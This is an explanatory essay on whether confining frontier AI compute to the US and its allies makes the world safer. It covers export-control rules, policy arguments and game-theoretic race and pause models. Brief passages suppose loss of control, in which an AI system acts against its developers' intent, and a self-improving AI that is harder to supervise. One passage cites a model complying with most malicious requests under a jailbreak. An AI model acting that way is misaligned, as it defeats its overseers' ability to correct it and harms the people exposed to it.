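# The safety case for keeping frontier AI compute within a few allied states

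## What would be kept within a few states, and how?

"Frontier compute" means the large clusters of advanced chips that developers need to train and run "frontier AI", the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. Supporters of keeping these clusters within the United States and a handful of partners argue that this makes the world safer, because a small group is easier to coordinate and monitor, and because it keeps dangerous capabilities from governments that would handle them badly. Critics answer that the security argument is a cover for seeking economic advantage, that refusing chips to China intensifies the race it is meant to calm, and that limiting who has compute concentrates power.

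The policy's main instrument is export controls, which the United States has used since October 2022 to keep advanced AI chips from China. These laws require a government licence before listed goods, software or technology go to listed destinations or users.

### Why compute, and why so few suppliers

Training sets a model's parameters, the numbers inside it that determine its output. The model predicts the next piece of a very long text, and the training program adjusts the parameters after each batch of text to reduce the errors. By a common rule of thumb, training takes about 6 × N × D arithmetic operations, where N is the number of parameters in use and D is the number of word-pieces in the text. With a trillion parameters and 20 trillion word-pieces, the total is 1.2 × 10²⁶ operations. One Nvidia H100, a data-centre chip from 2022, performs perhaps 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second,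 so the run would take about 9,500 years on one chip or five weeks on a hundred thousand. The chips must exchange partial results throughout the run, so developers put them at one site or a few closely linked ones.

Better methods keep reducing the compute needed to reach a given level of capability. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, cited an estimate that this amount halves every eight months. But advancing the frontier still takes exponentially more compute, according to CNAS's *Global Compute and National Security* (2025). The amount of compute that counts as frontier therefore changes over time, and a cluster that qualified two years ago may not qualify now.

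Few firms can supply the parts. Nvidia, in California, designs most of the leading chips, and TSMC fabricates them in Taiwan. Samsung runs a smaller advanced fabrication business in South Korea. Each processor needs stacks of high-bandwidth memory beside it to supply data fast enough, and these come from SK Hynix and Samsung in South Korea and Micron in the United States. Printing the finest circuit patterns requires extreme ultraviolet lithography machines, which only ASML in the Netherlands sells. Japanese companies such as Tokyo Electron make much of the equipment that coats, etches and cleans the silicon. These firms spent decades and enormous sums reaching their positions, and each has fitted its methods to those of its suppliers and customers. A newcomer can buy some of the machines and still lack the experience to make good chips with them.

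CNAS concluded that governments can control chips because chips are physical objects from a narrow supply chain, whereas ideas leak. Its example of a leak was DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model that roughly matched OpenAI's o1 a little over four months after o1 came out.

The proposal specifies "allied" states because Washington cannot close this supply chain alone. In *AI and the American Dream*, his testimony to the Senate banking committee, Feith (2026) credited cooperation with the Netherlands since 2019 for keeping extreme ultraviolet machines out of China. He also complained that Dutch and Japanese suppliers still sell China other chipmaking tools, and that American firms do too from offshore plants.

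### Who has the chips now

The United States and China control about 90% of the computing power that developers use to build and run frontier systems, according to Woodward and Rogoyski (2026), in *Sovereign by necessity?* The figure appears to come from an index of national AI capability that CNAS published in April 2026. Neither source is neutral. Woodward and Rogoyski, at the University of Surrey in Britain, argue that countries without frontier developers should build what AI capability they can, and a high figure helps their case. CNAS wants frontier training to stay in the United States and its closest allies. Frontier compute is already concentrated in very few states, but one of them is China, the main state that the policy is meant to exclude.

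US production of new AI chips far exceeds China's. Feith, a senior fellow at the Hudson Institute, told the senators that US production in 2026 would come to about 6.89 million B300-equivalents (the B300 is a recent Nvidia data-centre chip). Huawei, China's leading designer of AI chips, would make between 62,000 and 160,000, or 0.9% to 2.3% of the US total. Nvidia's best chips are also five to eight times as powerful as Huawei's, by the estimate Feith used, and the gap could reach 17 times by 2027.

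Feith took the production numbers from the Institute for Progress, another Washington think tank, which published them in an October 2025 paper on whether to sell China a chip from Nvidia's Blackwell generation. They are forecasts made before the year began. The comparison of chip quality comes from Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations, in an article whose title is a call to keep the controls. Feith was asking Congress to tighten them. A wide gap helps his case because it suggests that the controls work and that the United States has a lead worth protecting. A company that wants to sell chips in China benefits if Huawei looks like a close rival.

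Still, the gap is too large for bias alone to explain. Even if the institute's highest figure for Huawei were five times too low, Huawei would make only about 12% of what the United States does. Feith pointed out that leaders at Alibaba, Tencent and DeepSeek have publicly described a shortage of advanced chips as their main constraint.

"US production" here must mean chips that American firms design, because TSMC fabricates most of them in Taiwan. China's share of the compute in use is well above its share of new output, because Chinese companies also use many chips that Huawei didn't make. They bought some legally, rent some abroad, and got others through smuggling. Smuggled chips made up about a third of China's total compute at the end of 2025, by one estimate that Feith cited.

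The group of states holding frontier compute may also grow. In May 2025 the United States agreed to let the United Arab Emirates import 500,000 advanced Nvidia chips a year, alongside plans for a five-gigawatt campus in Abu Dhabi. CNAS supported the partnership on condition that safeguards stop the Gulf states from overtaking the United States. More broadly, it proposed keeping the largest clusters in the United States and its closest allies, and offering other partners "subfrontier" amounts of compute. Washington decides deal by deal which countries fall into each group.

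### How a US export control works

Suppose a server maker in Taiwan wants to sell machines containing Nvidia chips to the Malaysian subsidiary of a Chinese company. Whether it needs the US government's permission depends on a series of tests. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the US Commerce Department, writes and enforces these tests.

BIS keeps a list of controlled goods, each with a code. Advanced AI chips are listed under 3A090, and servers and other computers that contain them under 4A090.

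Whether a chip needs a licence also depends on its destination. BIS sorts countries into groups, and the most relevant here is D:5, the countries under a US arms embargo. It includes China, and the chip rules treat Macau the same way. Malaysia is not in D:5, and until November 2026 a shipment there would not have needed a licence because of its destination alone.

Since November 2023, sellers have needed a licence, whatever the destination, if the buyer or its ultimate parent company is based in a D:5 country or Macau. The law firm Holland & Knight (2026) listed the chip and server codes to which this test applies. Greenberg Traurig's *Enforcement Pause Has Limits* recounts that BIS had to restate the requirement on 31 May 2026 because a year earlier it had stopped enforcing a broader rule that contained it. In the meantime, Feith testified, subsidiaries of Chinese firms in Malaysia and Singapore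 had apparently been buying Blackwell servers. BIS can also require licences for sales to a particular company by putting it on the Entity List.

The Bureau of Industry and Security can still approve exports that require a licence. It reviews each application under a published policy, which can change while the list of controlled goods stays the same. In January 2026, *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) changed the policy for sales of Nvidia's H200 and comparable or weaker chips to China and Macau. Subject to conditions, it replaced a "presumption of denial", under which applicants should expect a refusal, with "case-by-case review", which leaves the outcome open. But no H200s had reached China by April, according to Feith, who thought the reason might be Beijing's reluctance to accept them as well as American strictness.

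American export controls apply to a Taiwanese seller through the foreign direct product rule, which extends US jurisdiction to goods made abroad if certain American technology, software or equipment went into making them. Advanced chip factories everywhere use American tools, so the rule reaches nearly every advanced AI chip, including those that never enter the United States. *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions* (Bureau of Industry and Security, December 2024) widened this reach. The controls also apply after the first sale. A "reexport" from one foreign country to another needs the same permission, as does a transfer between two parties inside one foreign country.

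### The rule of November 2026

For years this system had a large gap because it did not cover remote access, in which a customer uses computing power without owning the chips. In January 2009 BIS advised that selling computing capacity over a network was not an export, and it confirmed that view in 2014. Wiley Rein (2026) explained in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* that a data centre in Malaysia could therefore rent a Chinese company chips that it could not have sold to that company.

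BIS moved to close the hole on 16 November 2026 with an interim final rule, a type of rule that takes effect before the public has finished commenting on it. The stated aim, in Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), was to bring protections on remote access closer to those on physical shipments. ("Super intelligence" is the current US administration's term for AI in general.)

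The central provision still works through controls on hardware. Under the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), a supplier needs a licence if it knows its chips will go into a data centre anywhere in the world that gives a significant volume of compute to companies headquartered, or with an ultimate parent, in a D:5 country or Macau. The bureau will review applications case by case. If a data centre takes on such customers after receiving its chips, its owner or operator needs a licence too. Systems that recommend products or posts for online shops and social media are exempt.

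"Significant" means more than 12 million units of total processing performance, according to Morrison Foerster, in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). A chip's score is its peak speed, in trillions of operations a second, multiplied by the number of bits in the numbers it works on. An H100 scores about 15,800, so the threshold equals roughly 760 H100s, far fewer than the tens or hundreds of thousands of chips in a frontier training cluster. The low threshold makes it harder to assemble a large cluster from small rentals, and the rule also adds together the processing performance of data centres that share their work over a network. But the low threshold also covers many customers who rent too little to train a frontier model.

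A second provision adds five countries where the destination alone now triggers a licence requirement: Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil. The bureau cites a higher than normal risk that chips sent there will end up elsewhere, and the Secretary of Commerce can add more countries. *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026) reports that companies with headquarters or an ultimate parent in the United States are exempt from this requirement, provided someone files monthly reports. Access in these five countries therefore depends on who owns the cluster as well as where it is, so an American cloud company can fill a data centre in Malaysia without a licence while a Malaysian competitor has to apply for one.

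The rule also makes it harder for chip factories and packaging firms to show that an advanced chip made for a designer in a restricted country is not a controlled AI chip. And it formally repeals the AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025, which would have capped chip exports to most of the world but was never enforced.

The new rule took effect on 19 November 2026. Data centres that were already serving the restricted customers have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to obtain a licence to continue. Comments close on 19 January 2027. Shipments already in transit had a conditional 30-day grace period.

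At least one route remains open to Chinese companies. Nanos, Patel and Sherman (2026) observed in December, in *No Red Flags*, that these companies may still build data centres inside the United States and use them from abroad. The chips never leave the country, so they are not exported. This fits Wiley Rein's reading that the rule narrows, but does not abandon, the old position that renting out compute is not an export.

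### Chips, rented compute and finished models

A government can deny another country access to AI in three ways, which news coverage often treats as one policy. It can bar the country from buying chips, bar its companies from renting chips elsewhere, or bar those companies from using a finished model that someone else has trained, such as a chatbot or coding agent.

The United States tried the last of these in June 2026, when the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic, an American developer, to obtain licences before giving any foreign person access to its two most advanced models. Anthropic could not quickly tell foreign users from domestic ones, so it switched the models off for everyone, and businesses and governments in allied countries lost access without warning, as Woodward and Rogoyski describe. The order did not cover chips, and a country under the strictest chip controls can still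 subscribe to foreign models where their makers allow it, or download open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can run.

The safety case concerns who can train a frontier model, so it covers chips and rented compute but not finished models. A laboratory that rents 100,000 chips can train the same model as one that owns them. A subscription to a finished model gives no comparable power, with the partial exception of distillation, in which a developer trains its own model on the outputs of a stronger one and gains some of the stronger model's ability with less compute.

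## Why might fewer frontier-capable states be safer?

A "frontier-capable" state is one where someone can train a frontier model. People who want few such states give four reasons. They argue that fewer states could coordinate more easily, that dangerous capabilities would be kept from governments that would handle them badly, that a country well ahead of its rivals could spend time on safety without losing its lead, and that democracies would decide how the world uses the technology. These arguments depend on different facts and lead to different policies towards China, though advocates often don't separate them.

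### Coordination

Suppose several governments fear loss of control, in which an AI system acts against its developers' intent in ways they cannot stop or correct. All of them want to slow AI development, but each will do so only if it expects the others to do the same. An agreement between two states involves one relationship, while an agreement among five involves ten, and trouble in any of them can end the agreement. If each state independently had a 90% chance of keeping its word, an agreement between two would hold 81% of the time and an agreement among five only 59%.

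Sam Winter-Levy described this worry in an article on American AI exports for the Carnegie Endowment (2024), a think tank in Washington. Competition with China already tempts both sides to cut corners, he wrote. By exporting large clusters, the United States could turn it into "a race among three, four, or more players", with even less room for testing and safeguards. The full argument has four premises:

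1. Slowing down at some point would make AI development safer.
2. A smaller group of states can more easily agree to slow down and check that everyone complies.
3. Restricting compute keeps the group small.
4. The group is willing to agree, and it includes every state that could wreck the agreement by carrying on alone.

The last premise is hard to satisfy because China is already frontier-capable, so an agreement among the allies would leave out the state most able to carry on. Refusing large clusters to the Gulf states or India could still stop a two-way race from becoming a five-way one, but that supports keeping the number at two rather than pushing China out.

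### Non-proliferation

In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety, former Google CEO Eric Schmidt, and Alexandr Wang, then head of Scale AI, proposed that governments treat advanced AI chips as they treat enriched uranium. They want to keep the chips from "rogue actors", meaning terrorist groups and small pariah states. They argue that the threat of retaliation can restrain a superpower, but that terrorists are less predictable, so governments have to limit what terrorists can do.

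Their plan has three layers. Under "compute security", sellers of high-end chips would need licences naming the chips and their recipient, and owners would report every resale or move. Inspectors would visit data centres, and cameras that reveal tampering would confirm the chips were still there. A chip could also use signal delays to estimate its location to within tens or hundreds of kilometres, and shut down if it was in the wrong country. "Information security" means protecting model weights (the trained parameters) from thieves and disloyal employees. "AI security" covers safeguards on models the public can use, such as training them to refuse dangerous requests and checking the identity of customers who want sensitive capabilities.

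The non-proliferation argument needs these premises:

1. Some governments or groups would misuse a powerful model, or would fail to guard it.
2. Without large amounts of compute, they cannot get one.
3. The states that keep frontier compute guard their own models well enough.

To support the second premise, Hendrycks and colleagues cite a correlation of over 95% between the compute used to train a model and its performance on standard tests. That shows why a poor group could not train a frontier model, but such a group might still steal or download one. The three authors recognize this, and they think the public release of weights that could help someone make weapons of mass destruction may be a far greater threat than theft by a rival superpower. They propose an international ban on releasing models with the skills of an expert virologist. An American company that published such a model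 would defeat the purpose of chip controls as thoroughly as a Chinese company would. Hendrycks and colleagues also describe non-proliferation as a temporary way to gain time for measures such as strengthening infrastructure and stockpiling protective equipment.

Other supporters apply the argument to friendly states. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, wrote a widely read memo in 2024 opposing frontier data centres in the Gulf. In Winter-Levy's summary of the case, a host government with physical access could steal model weights more easily, or seize the site if it thought a breakthrough was near, as Egypt seized the Suez Canal in 1956. The AI Diffusion Rule followed similar reasoning. It aimed to keep chips secure and under American oversight wherever they went, according to *The AI Diffusion Framework* from the Center for Strategic and International Studies.

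None of this singles out China, and Hendrycks and colleagues do not try to exclude it from the frontier. They want to stop chip smuggling, including to China, but they think it implausible that American laboratories could be made secure against Chinese espionage. They would encourage Beijing to track its own chips, much as the United States helped Russia secure nuclear material after the Soviet collapse. But the Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control*, which criticizes the controls, describes how American policy moved from a general concern about misuse in 2021 and 2022 to a concern about China in particular.

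### Slack

"Slack" here means time that a leader can spend on safety without being overtaken. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, gave an example in a February 2025 interview with ChinaTalk, a newsletter and podcast. If the United States were two years ahead of China, it could perhaps spend six months making its systems safe and still be well ahead. If the two were level, any delay would give China the lead, and American opponents of AI regulation could fairly say so.

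A country can widen its lead by speeding up or by slowing its rival down. Amodei prefers to rely on export controls as far as possible, because speeding up uses the time that he wants for safety. He presented this as his best guess and said that it might be futile. It depends on four things:

1. Export controls produce a lead of useful length.
2. The leader spends some of it on safety.
3. The follower does not close the gap in the meantime through theft, distillation or published research.
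4. Extra time makes the systems safer.

Competition between companies makes the second premise doubtful. A two-year American lead gives Anthropic no slack if OpenAI is two months behind it. Amodei answered in the interview that a single law can bind all the Western companies, whereas no authority has power over both the United States and China. The slack argument therefore needs domestic regulation as well as export controls, or the companies will use up the lead by racing each other.

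In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) wrote that a slowdown in 2023 would have made little sense because the models were then too weak to teach researchers much about the dangers. He now thinks an extra year or two, used well, could greatly reduce the risk.

### Values

In most public statements, supporters of chip controls say that democracies should lead. In The Wall Street Journal's *Trump Can Keep America's AI Advantage* (2025), Amodei and Matt Pottinger, a former deputy national security adviser, wrote about securing a historic advantage for the United States and "the free world". Chhabra (2025), testifying to the Senate for Anthropic, described the choice as whether democratic or authoritarian values will set the standard for AI.

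The longest defence comes from Amodei, in *The Adolescence of Technology*, published in January 2026. Dictators need people to carry out their orders, he argues, and people sometimes refuse. AI surveillance and autonomous weapons would remove that limit. A country with very powerful AI could also dominate countries without it. And since each generation of AI can help to build the next, the leader's advantage may keep growing until nobody can catch up. The premises are:

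1. Whoever first builds the most capable AI gains lasting power over others.
2. Democracies would use this power better than authoritarian governments, and would remain democracies while they held it.
3. Denying chips to authoritarian governments keeps them behind during the decisive years.

Amodei himself has doubts about part of the second premise. He lists the Chinese Communist Party first among the actors he fears and democracies with advanced AI second. He includes democracies because AI tools need so few people to operate them that a government could get around the usual safeguards.

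In *On DeepSeek and Export Controls* (January 2025), Amodei predicted that AI smarter than almost all humans at almost everything would need millions of chips and would probably arrive in 2026 or 2027. If China could not get that many chips, he argued, only the United States and its allies would have such systems, at least for a time, and the world would be "unipolar". If it could, the world would be "bipolar", and China might then pull ahead by putting more of its talent and industry into military uses. He called well-enforced export controls the most important factor in which of these worlds we get.

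Bauschard (2026), in *The Race to What?*, agrees that the United States cannot stop while China continues, but finds the first premise "more asserted than demonstrated". He asks which capabilities the lead is in, how large it must be, and how a slightly better model leads to military domination when factories, energy and logistics also matter. He also asks why anyone should assume that the United States will still control AI if it becomes powerful enough to outweigh those factors. Amodei's argument about self-improvement partly explains how a small lead could matter, but it makes the question about control harder to answer, because an AI that improves itself quickly is also harder to supervise.

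### Anthropic's two scenarios for 2028

Anthropic's *2028* (May 2026) combines the arguments from slack and values with some of the argument from non-proliferation. The company estimated that American models were at least several months ahead of the best Chinese ones. It thought the United States and its allies could "lock in" a 12-to-24-month lead by 2028 if they acted at once.

In the first scenario, governments stop chip smuggling, close off rented compute abroad, tighten controls on chipmaking tools and curb distillation. By 2028 American models are 12 to 24 months ahead and the lead is growing. When an American laboratory releases a major new capability that year, China has no equivalent until 2029 or 2030. Democracies use the interval to write the rules and strengthen their computer defences. Chinese AI companies have few customers outside a narrow group of autocracies, and Washington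 has more leverage over Beijing, including on AI governance.

In the second scenario, the gaps stay open or the United States loosens its controls. Chinese models are only a few months behind, and China uses them faster across its economy and armed forces. Its military hackers get further into foreign infrastructure. Huawei and Alibaba supply older chips and cheap, adequate models to fill data centres in poorer countries, which gives Beijing influence there.

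Anthropic argues that in a neck-and-neck race, companies in the United States and China would probably feel more pressure to release models without prudent safety measures, and governments might hesitate to regulate for fear of falling behind. This claim is plausible. Alongside it, Anthropic notes that only 3 of 13 leading Chinese laboratories had published any safety evaluations as of 2025, and that when testers used a common jailbreaking technique, one DeepSeek model went along with 94% of plainly malicious requests, while American models did so for only 8%. These figures suggest that Chinese developers are less careful, which helps the non-proliferation argument, but they don't show that a close race makes developers less careful.

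The gap in the second scenario is also about the size of the one Anthropic reported in May 2026, so the scenario's neck-and-neck world is roughly the present one. Although no law required it, Anthropic has since agreed to give outside evaluators continuing access to its work. A narrow lead evidently doesn't rule out all caution, although letting evaluators in is a much smaller sacrifice than falling months behind.

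Anthropic does not show how it arrived at 12 to 24 months, but it gives reasons to expect the compute gap to widen, including an estimate that Huawei's output will fall from 4% of Nvidia's total processing performance in 2026 to 2% in 2027. The November 2026 rule on remote access covers part of what the first scenario assumes.

### Control, diffusion and leverage

Some people in Washington who want American leadership do not want to keep compute within a few states. Winter-Levy interviewed dozens of officials, executives and analysts and sorted their views into three strategies, though he admits the groupings are crude.

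Supporters of control would share the most advanced technology only with Australia, Britain, Canada and New Zealand, probably Japan, the Netherlands and South Korea, and perhaps some other advanced democracies. They would exclude India, Saudi Arabia, Turkey and the United Arab Emirates. Many supporters are national security officials and analysts who expect dramatic advances soon, which would make even a short lead very valuable. They draw on all four arguments. Feith, who describes compute as China's "principal chokepoint", is in this camp.

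Supporters of diffusion want American chips and models to spread quickly. They include much of the US technology industry and analysts who expect AI to change economies over decades, as electricity did. They mostly reject the non-proliferation and slack arguments because they think controls gain little time and encourage other countries to build rival supply chains. But they draw the opposite conclusion from the values argument. If AI systems carry the values of the places that make them, they argue, America should sell as many as it can before China does. *Overly Stringent Export Controls Chip Away at American AI Leadership* (2025), from the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a Washington think tank, made a similar case for selling to China itself. It accepted a ban on sales to the Chinese military but called cutting American firms off from the whole Chinese market "a cure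 worse than the disease".

Those who favour leverage would sell chips in exchange for concessions. Some, such as Lennart Heim, then at the RAND Corporation, and Cullen O'Keefe of the Institute for Law & AI, would ask buyers to guard model weights, report incidents and meet other safety standards. This approach draws on non-proliferation and coordination, but it replaces a fixed list of trusted states with conditions that a state can meet. Others would trade chips for favours that have little to do with AI safety, such as military bases or votes at the United Nations.

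Real policies mix the three. Carnegie Endowment's *The Trump Administration May Be About to Repeal the AI Diffusion Rule* (2025) describes the rule as an attempt to balance control, leverage, and the promotion of American products.

### How the arguments conflict

The values and coordination arguments can conflict over how many states should have frontier compute. In a June 2026 essay, Amodei proposed a coalition of democracies that would share chips freely among themselves, deny them to adversaries, and gradually admit other countries that met its standards, ideally until the whole world had joined. This fits the values argument, which is compatible with forty frontier-capable democracies. It works against the coordination argument unless the coalition can bind its members, and Amodei would leave each member full authority over its own affairs.

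The lead is another source of conflict, because every month the leader spends on safety takes a month off the advantage that, according to the values argument, democracies need. In Anthropic's first scenario the lead is still growing in 2028, which suggests that developers have given up little of it. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) acknowledged a similar tension within the industry, writing that a company in front has more influence over the others' safety practices but that "being ahead also accelerates the field".

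The arguments are hardest to reconcile over China. A worldwide slowdown would need China as a partner, and Hendrycks and colleagues also need its help to keep chips from terrorists. Under the slack and values arguments, China should be far behind. Amodei wants both, and under his plan for pacing AI development the United States would seek coordination with China "while also holding the line on export controls". Anthropic defends this combination by arguing that safety talks are most likely to succeed when America has a large lead, because the lead gives Washington influence.

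A China that was far behind might accept limits in return for access to technology it could not build. But if Washington will not relax its export controls, it can't offer the chips that Chinese companies most want. Beijing might also see an agreement to limit capabilities as a way of making its inferiority permanent. Hendrycks and colleagues predict that a superpower facing a large disadvantage in AI would sabotage its rival's projects rather than accept its terms. The Center for American Progress, a left-leaning Washington think tank, urged the American delegation to a September 2026 dialogue to start discussing how both countries could moderate the pace of AI development. The gap between them was still only months at the time.

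## Do more competitors make a race more dangerous?

The coordination argument assumes that every additional frontier-capable state makes a race more dangerous and a pause (an agreed halt to training above some level of capability or compute) harder to keep. Economists and philosophers have built small mathematical models of both problems. Nobody can measure most of the quantities in these models, so the numbers below are illustrations, not forecasts. The models help identify what must be true for the assumption to hold.

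### The race to build first

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, described teams racing to build the first very powerful AI, each tempted to finish sooner by skimping on precautions. Their model uses five quantities:

- *n* is the number of teams.
- *c* is a team's capability, a random number between 0 and μ.
- *μ* sets how much capability matters. When it is large, skill mostly decides the race. When it is small, a weak team can easily win by cutting corners.
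- *s* is the level of safety a team chooses, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety).
- *e* is enmity, from 0 (teams don't care who wins) to 1 (a rival's success is as bad as a disaster).

The team with the highest c − s wins. Its AI works safely with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s. A team scores 1 if its own AI succeeds, 1 − e if a rival's does, and 0 if there is a disaster.

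Suppose two teams know nothing about anyone's capability, including their own, and both choose the same safety level s. Each has a 1/2 chance of winning. If one team lowers its safety by a small amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/μ. Winning instead of losing is worth se, so the expected gain is ε × se/μ. Lowering safety also raises the chance of disaster by ε if the team wins, so the expected loss is ε × 1/2. Neither team wants to change its choice when the gain equals the loss, at s = μ/(2e). With μ = 1 and e = 1, each team gives up half its safety and the chance of disaster is 50%.

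With n teams, each team chooses s = μ/(en), up to a maximum of 1. Five teams with the same μ and e would choose s = 0.2, for an 80% chance of disaster. s falls as teams are added because cutting corners improves a team's odds of winning by as much as before, but the team is less likely to win and so less likely to cause the disaster itself.

In this version of the model, the number of teams (n) and the enmity between them (e) affect the danger only through their product. A policy that cuts the number of teams from three to two but raises enmity from 0.5 to 0.75 therefore doesn't change the danger. The safety case for chip controls depends on removing competitors without making the remaining ones much more hostile.

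Armstrong and colleagues also considered teams that know only their own capability, and teams that know everyone's. In the first case a team with capability c chooses s = c/(en − e + 1), so weak teams take the most risk. In the second, the winner's safety is Δ/e, where Δ is its lead over the second-best team. The maximum is again 1. Their formulas give these chances of disaster when enmity is 0.5:

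| Importance of capability (μ) | Teams | No information | Own capability only | Everyone's capability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 1 | 5 | 60% | 72% | 67% |
| 2 | 2 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| 2 | 5 | 20% | 44% | 45% |
| 4 | 2 | 0% | 4.7% | 12% |
| 4 | 5 | 0% | 4.0% | 27% |

More enmity doesn't lower the risk in any of the three cases. The race is always safest when competitors know no one's capability, including their own. Knowing everyone's capability is safer here than knowing only one's own when μ is 1, but more dangerous when μ is 2 or 4. At maximum enmity, knowing everyone's capability is never the safer of the two.

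More teams usually raise the risk, except when teams know only their own capability and capability matters a great deal. In that case, only weak teams cut corners on safety, and a weak team is less likely to beat four rivals than one. At an enmity of 0.5, a race among five teams becomes safer than a race between two once μ, which measures how much capability matters, passes about 3.8.

AI developers can test one another's released models but not their unreleased ones, so the last column probably fits their situation best. In that column, more teams make the race more dangerous because the top two tend to be closer together. The average lead is a third of μ with two teams and a sixth with five. But a newcomer that everyone knows to be far behind both leaders doesn't change Δ, so it doesn't change the winner's safety. The model therefore gives more support to widening the lead over China than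 to keeping out a distant third state.

### Close races and frustrated laggards

Armstrong and colleagues assumed that the highest score always wins. *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) models a race between two states in which luck also affects who wins. A parameter m, "decisiveness", sets how much a small advantage matters. A state whose score is 0.1 higher than its rival's has a 52% chance of winning when m is 1, 73% when m is 10, and 99% when m is 50.

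More decisive races are usually more dangerous, because the same small cut in safety raises a state's chance of winning by more. Decisiveness also determines whether openness helps. States that can see each other's progress may find that they are far apart and feel less pressure, or that they are nearly level and drop their precautions. In one of the paper's simulations, open information is safer when decisiveness (m) is below about 6 and more dangerous above it.

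Emery-Xu and colleagues illustrated this with the Cold War. After the Soviet Union launched Sputnik in 1957, the United States could see that it was narrowly behind and hurried to catch up. In the missile race, the US Air Force wrongly believed that the Soviets were far ahead. By 1961, when the US government learned the truth, the United States had 40 intercontinental missiles and the Soviet Union had 4. These cases show that the mechanism is plausible, but they don't test it, because Emery-Xu and colleagues chose them to fit the model.

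The paper also drops the assumption that only the winner can cause a disaster. This fits AI better, because a laboratory in second place could also lose control of a model. A state that makes its own work safer then gets less protection, because the other state can still cause the disaster. In the version with no information and maximum enmity, safety falls by half if the loser's precautions matter as much as the winner's. A democracy also takes more risks against an autocracy than against another democracy if autocracies mind disasters less, as the paper assumes.

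A wide lead is not always safe. In *Safety Not Guaranteed* (2022), Eoghan Stafford, Robert Trager and Allan Dafoe modelled states that can deploy a technology now or wait until they understand it better. If enmity is moderate or the trailing state is very weak, that state waits unless it catches up. But if enmity is high and the trailing state is fairly capable, it takes the risk of deploying a version it doesn't fully understand. In that case, letting it catch up would make both sides safer.

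A simpler calculation shows why. Suppose victory is worth 0, defeat −0.4 and disaster −1, and rushing carries a 10% chance of disaster.

- A state level with its rival has a 50% chance of winning if it is careful and 60% if it rushes. Its expected score is −0.20 if careful and −0.22 if it rushes, so it is careful.
- A capable laggard can raise its chance from 10% to 30% by rushing. It scores −0.36 if careful and −0.34 if it rushes, so it gambles.
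- A hopeless laggard can raise its chance only from 0% to 2%. It scores −0.40 if careful and −0.45 if it rushes, so it gives up.

These inputs are invented, and the calculation ignores how the leader would respond, but it shows a problem with trying to push a close rival far behind. The rival may spend years behind but still capable before its position becomes hopeless, and a government can't easily tell when that stage has ended.

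In *The IAEA Solution* (2022), Stafford and Trager also looked for a bargain that would stop such a race. The laggard gives up one kind of technology, and the leader shares other discoveries in return. When the rewards of being first are high, the bargain works only if the gap between the two is of intermediate size.

### One breach can end a pause

States that have agreed to pause face another danger, because any one of them can resume training. *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) shows how a group whose members can each act alone may cause harm even when they all want the common good. Suppose several scientists could each publish the recipe for a dangerous virus. Each estimates whether publication would do more good than harm, and each estimate contains a random error. If publication would be harmful, and each scientist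 has a probability p of wrongly thinking otherwise, the chance that at least one of n scientists publishes is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. The most optimistic person decides for everyone, and that person's estimate tends to be further from the truth in a larger group. In the paper's main example, one person acts wrongly about 16% of the time, but at least one member of a group of four does so about 50% of the time.

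The same formula applies to a pause if each state has a fixed chance, p, of breaking it each year, whether from error or self-interest. If p is 5%, the chance of at least one breach in a year is 9.8% for two states, 22.6% for five and 40.1% for ten. Over five years, this rises to 40% for two states and 72% for five.

These figures are based on the assumption that states decide independently. If they all respond to the same events in the same way, the annual chance of a breach stays at 5% no matter how many states there are. If half of each state's 5% comes from shocks that would make every state break the pause at once, such as a war, five states have a 14.4% chance of a breach, compared with 22.6% if they decide independently. If no two states ever break the pause in the same year, the figure rises only to 25%. Close allies' choices are probably more correlated than rivals' choices, so adding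 an ally should increase the danger by less than the simple formula implies.

States also differ in how likely they are to break their word. If the United States and China each had a 10% chance of breaking the pause in a given year, and three smaller states each had a 1% chance, there would be a 21.4% chance that at least one of the five broke it. Excluding the three smaller states would lower that chance only to 19%.

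If every state must consent before a pause can begin, adding states also raises the chance that one refuses. Bostrom and colleagues give the example of the UN Security Council, where any of the five permanent members can veto a resolution.

Agents who understand the curse can correct for it by asking what they should conclude if everyone else has decided against acting. *Rational unilateralists aren't so cursed*, a post on the forum LessWrong, argues that people often overlook this and treat the curse as a flaw of group action in general. In one example from Bostrom and colleagues, each agent should act only if it estimates the benefit at more than 0.54 when there are two agents, or more than 1 when there are four. This correction solves the problem of honest error, but it doesn't restrain a state that breaks a pause because it expects to gain at the others' expense.

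A more basic objection is that some unilateral acts are good. *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* notes that Bostrom and colleagues conceded that history does not clearly support their advice to conform. If a pause were a mistake, a larger group would be more likely to contain a state willing to end it. The case for a small group therefore depends on the pause being worth keeping.

### When self-interest can hold a pause together

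So far we have assumed that each state has a fixed chance of breaking the pause. In practice, that chance depends on what the state would lose by doing so. Suppose n states pause. In each period, a pausing state forgoes economic and military gains worth c and reduces the danger to every state, including itself, by an amount worth b. Any breach ends the pause permanently.

If everyone pauses, each state gets nb − c per period. A state that resumes training gets (n − 1)b for one period, because the others are still pausing, and nothing afterwards. Let δ be the weight a state puts on the next period relative to this one, from 0 (it cares only about today) to 1 (it cares equally about both). Pausing indefinitely is worth (nb − c)/(1 − δ), so the pause holds if

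(nb − c)/(1 − δ) ≥ (n − 1)b,

which simplifies to

δ ≥ (c − b)/((n − 1)b).

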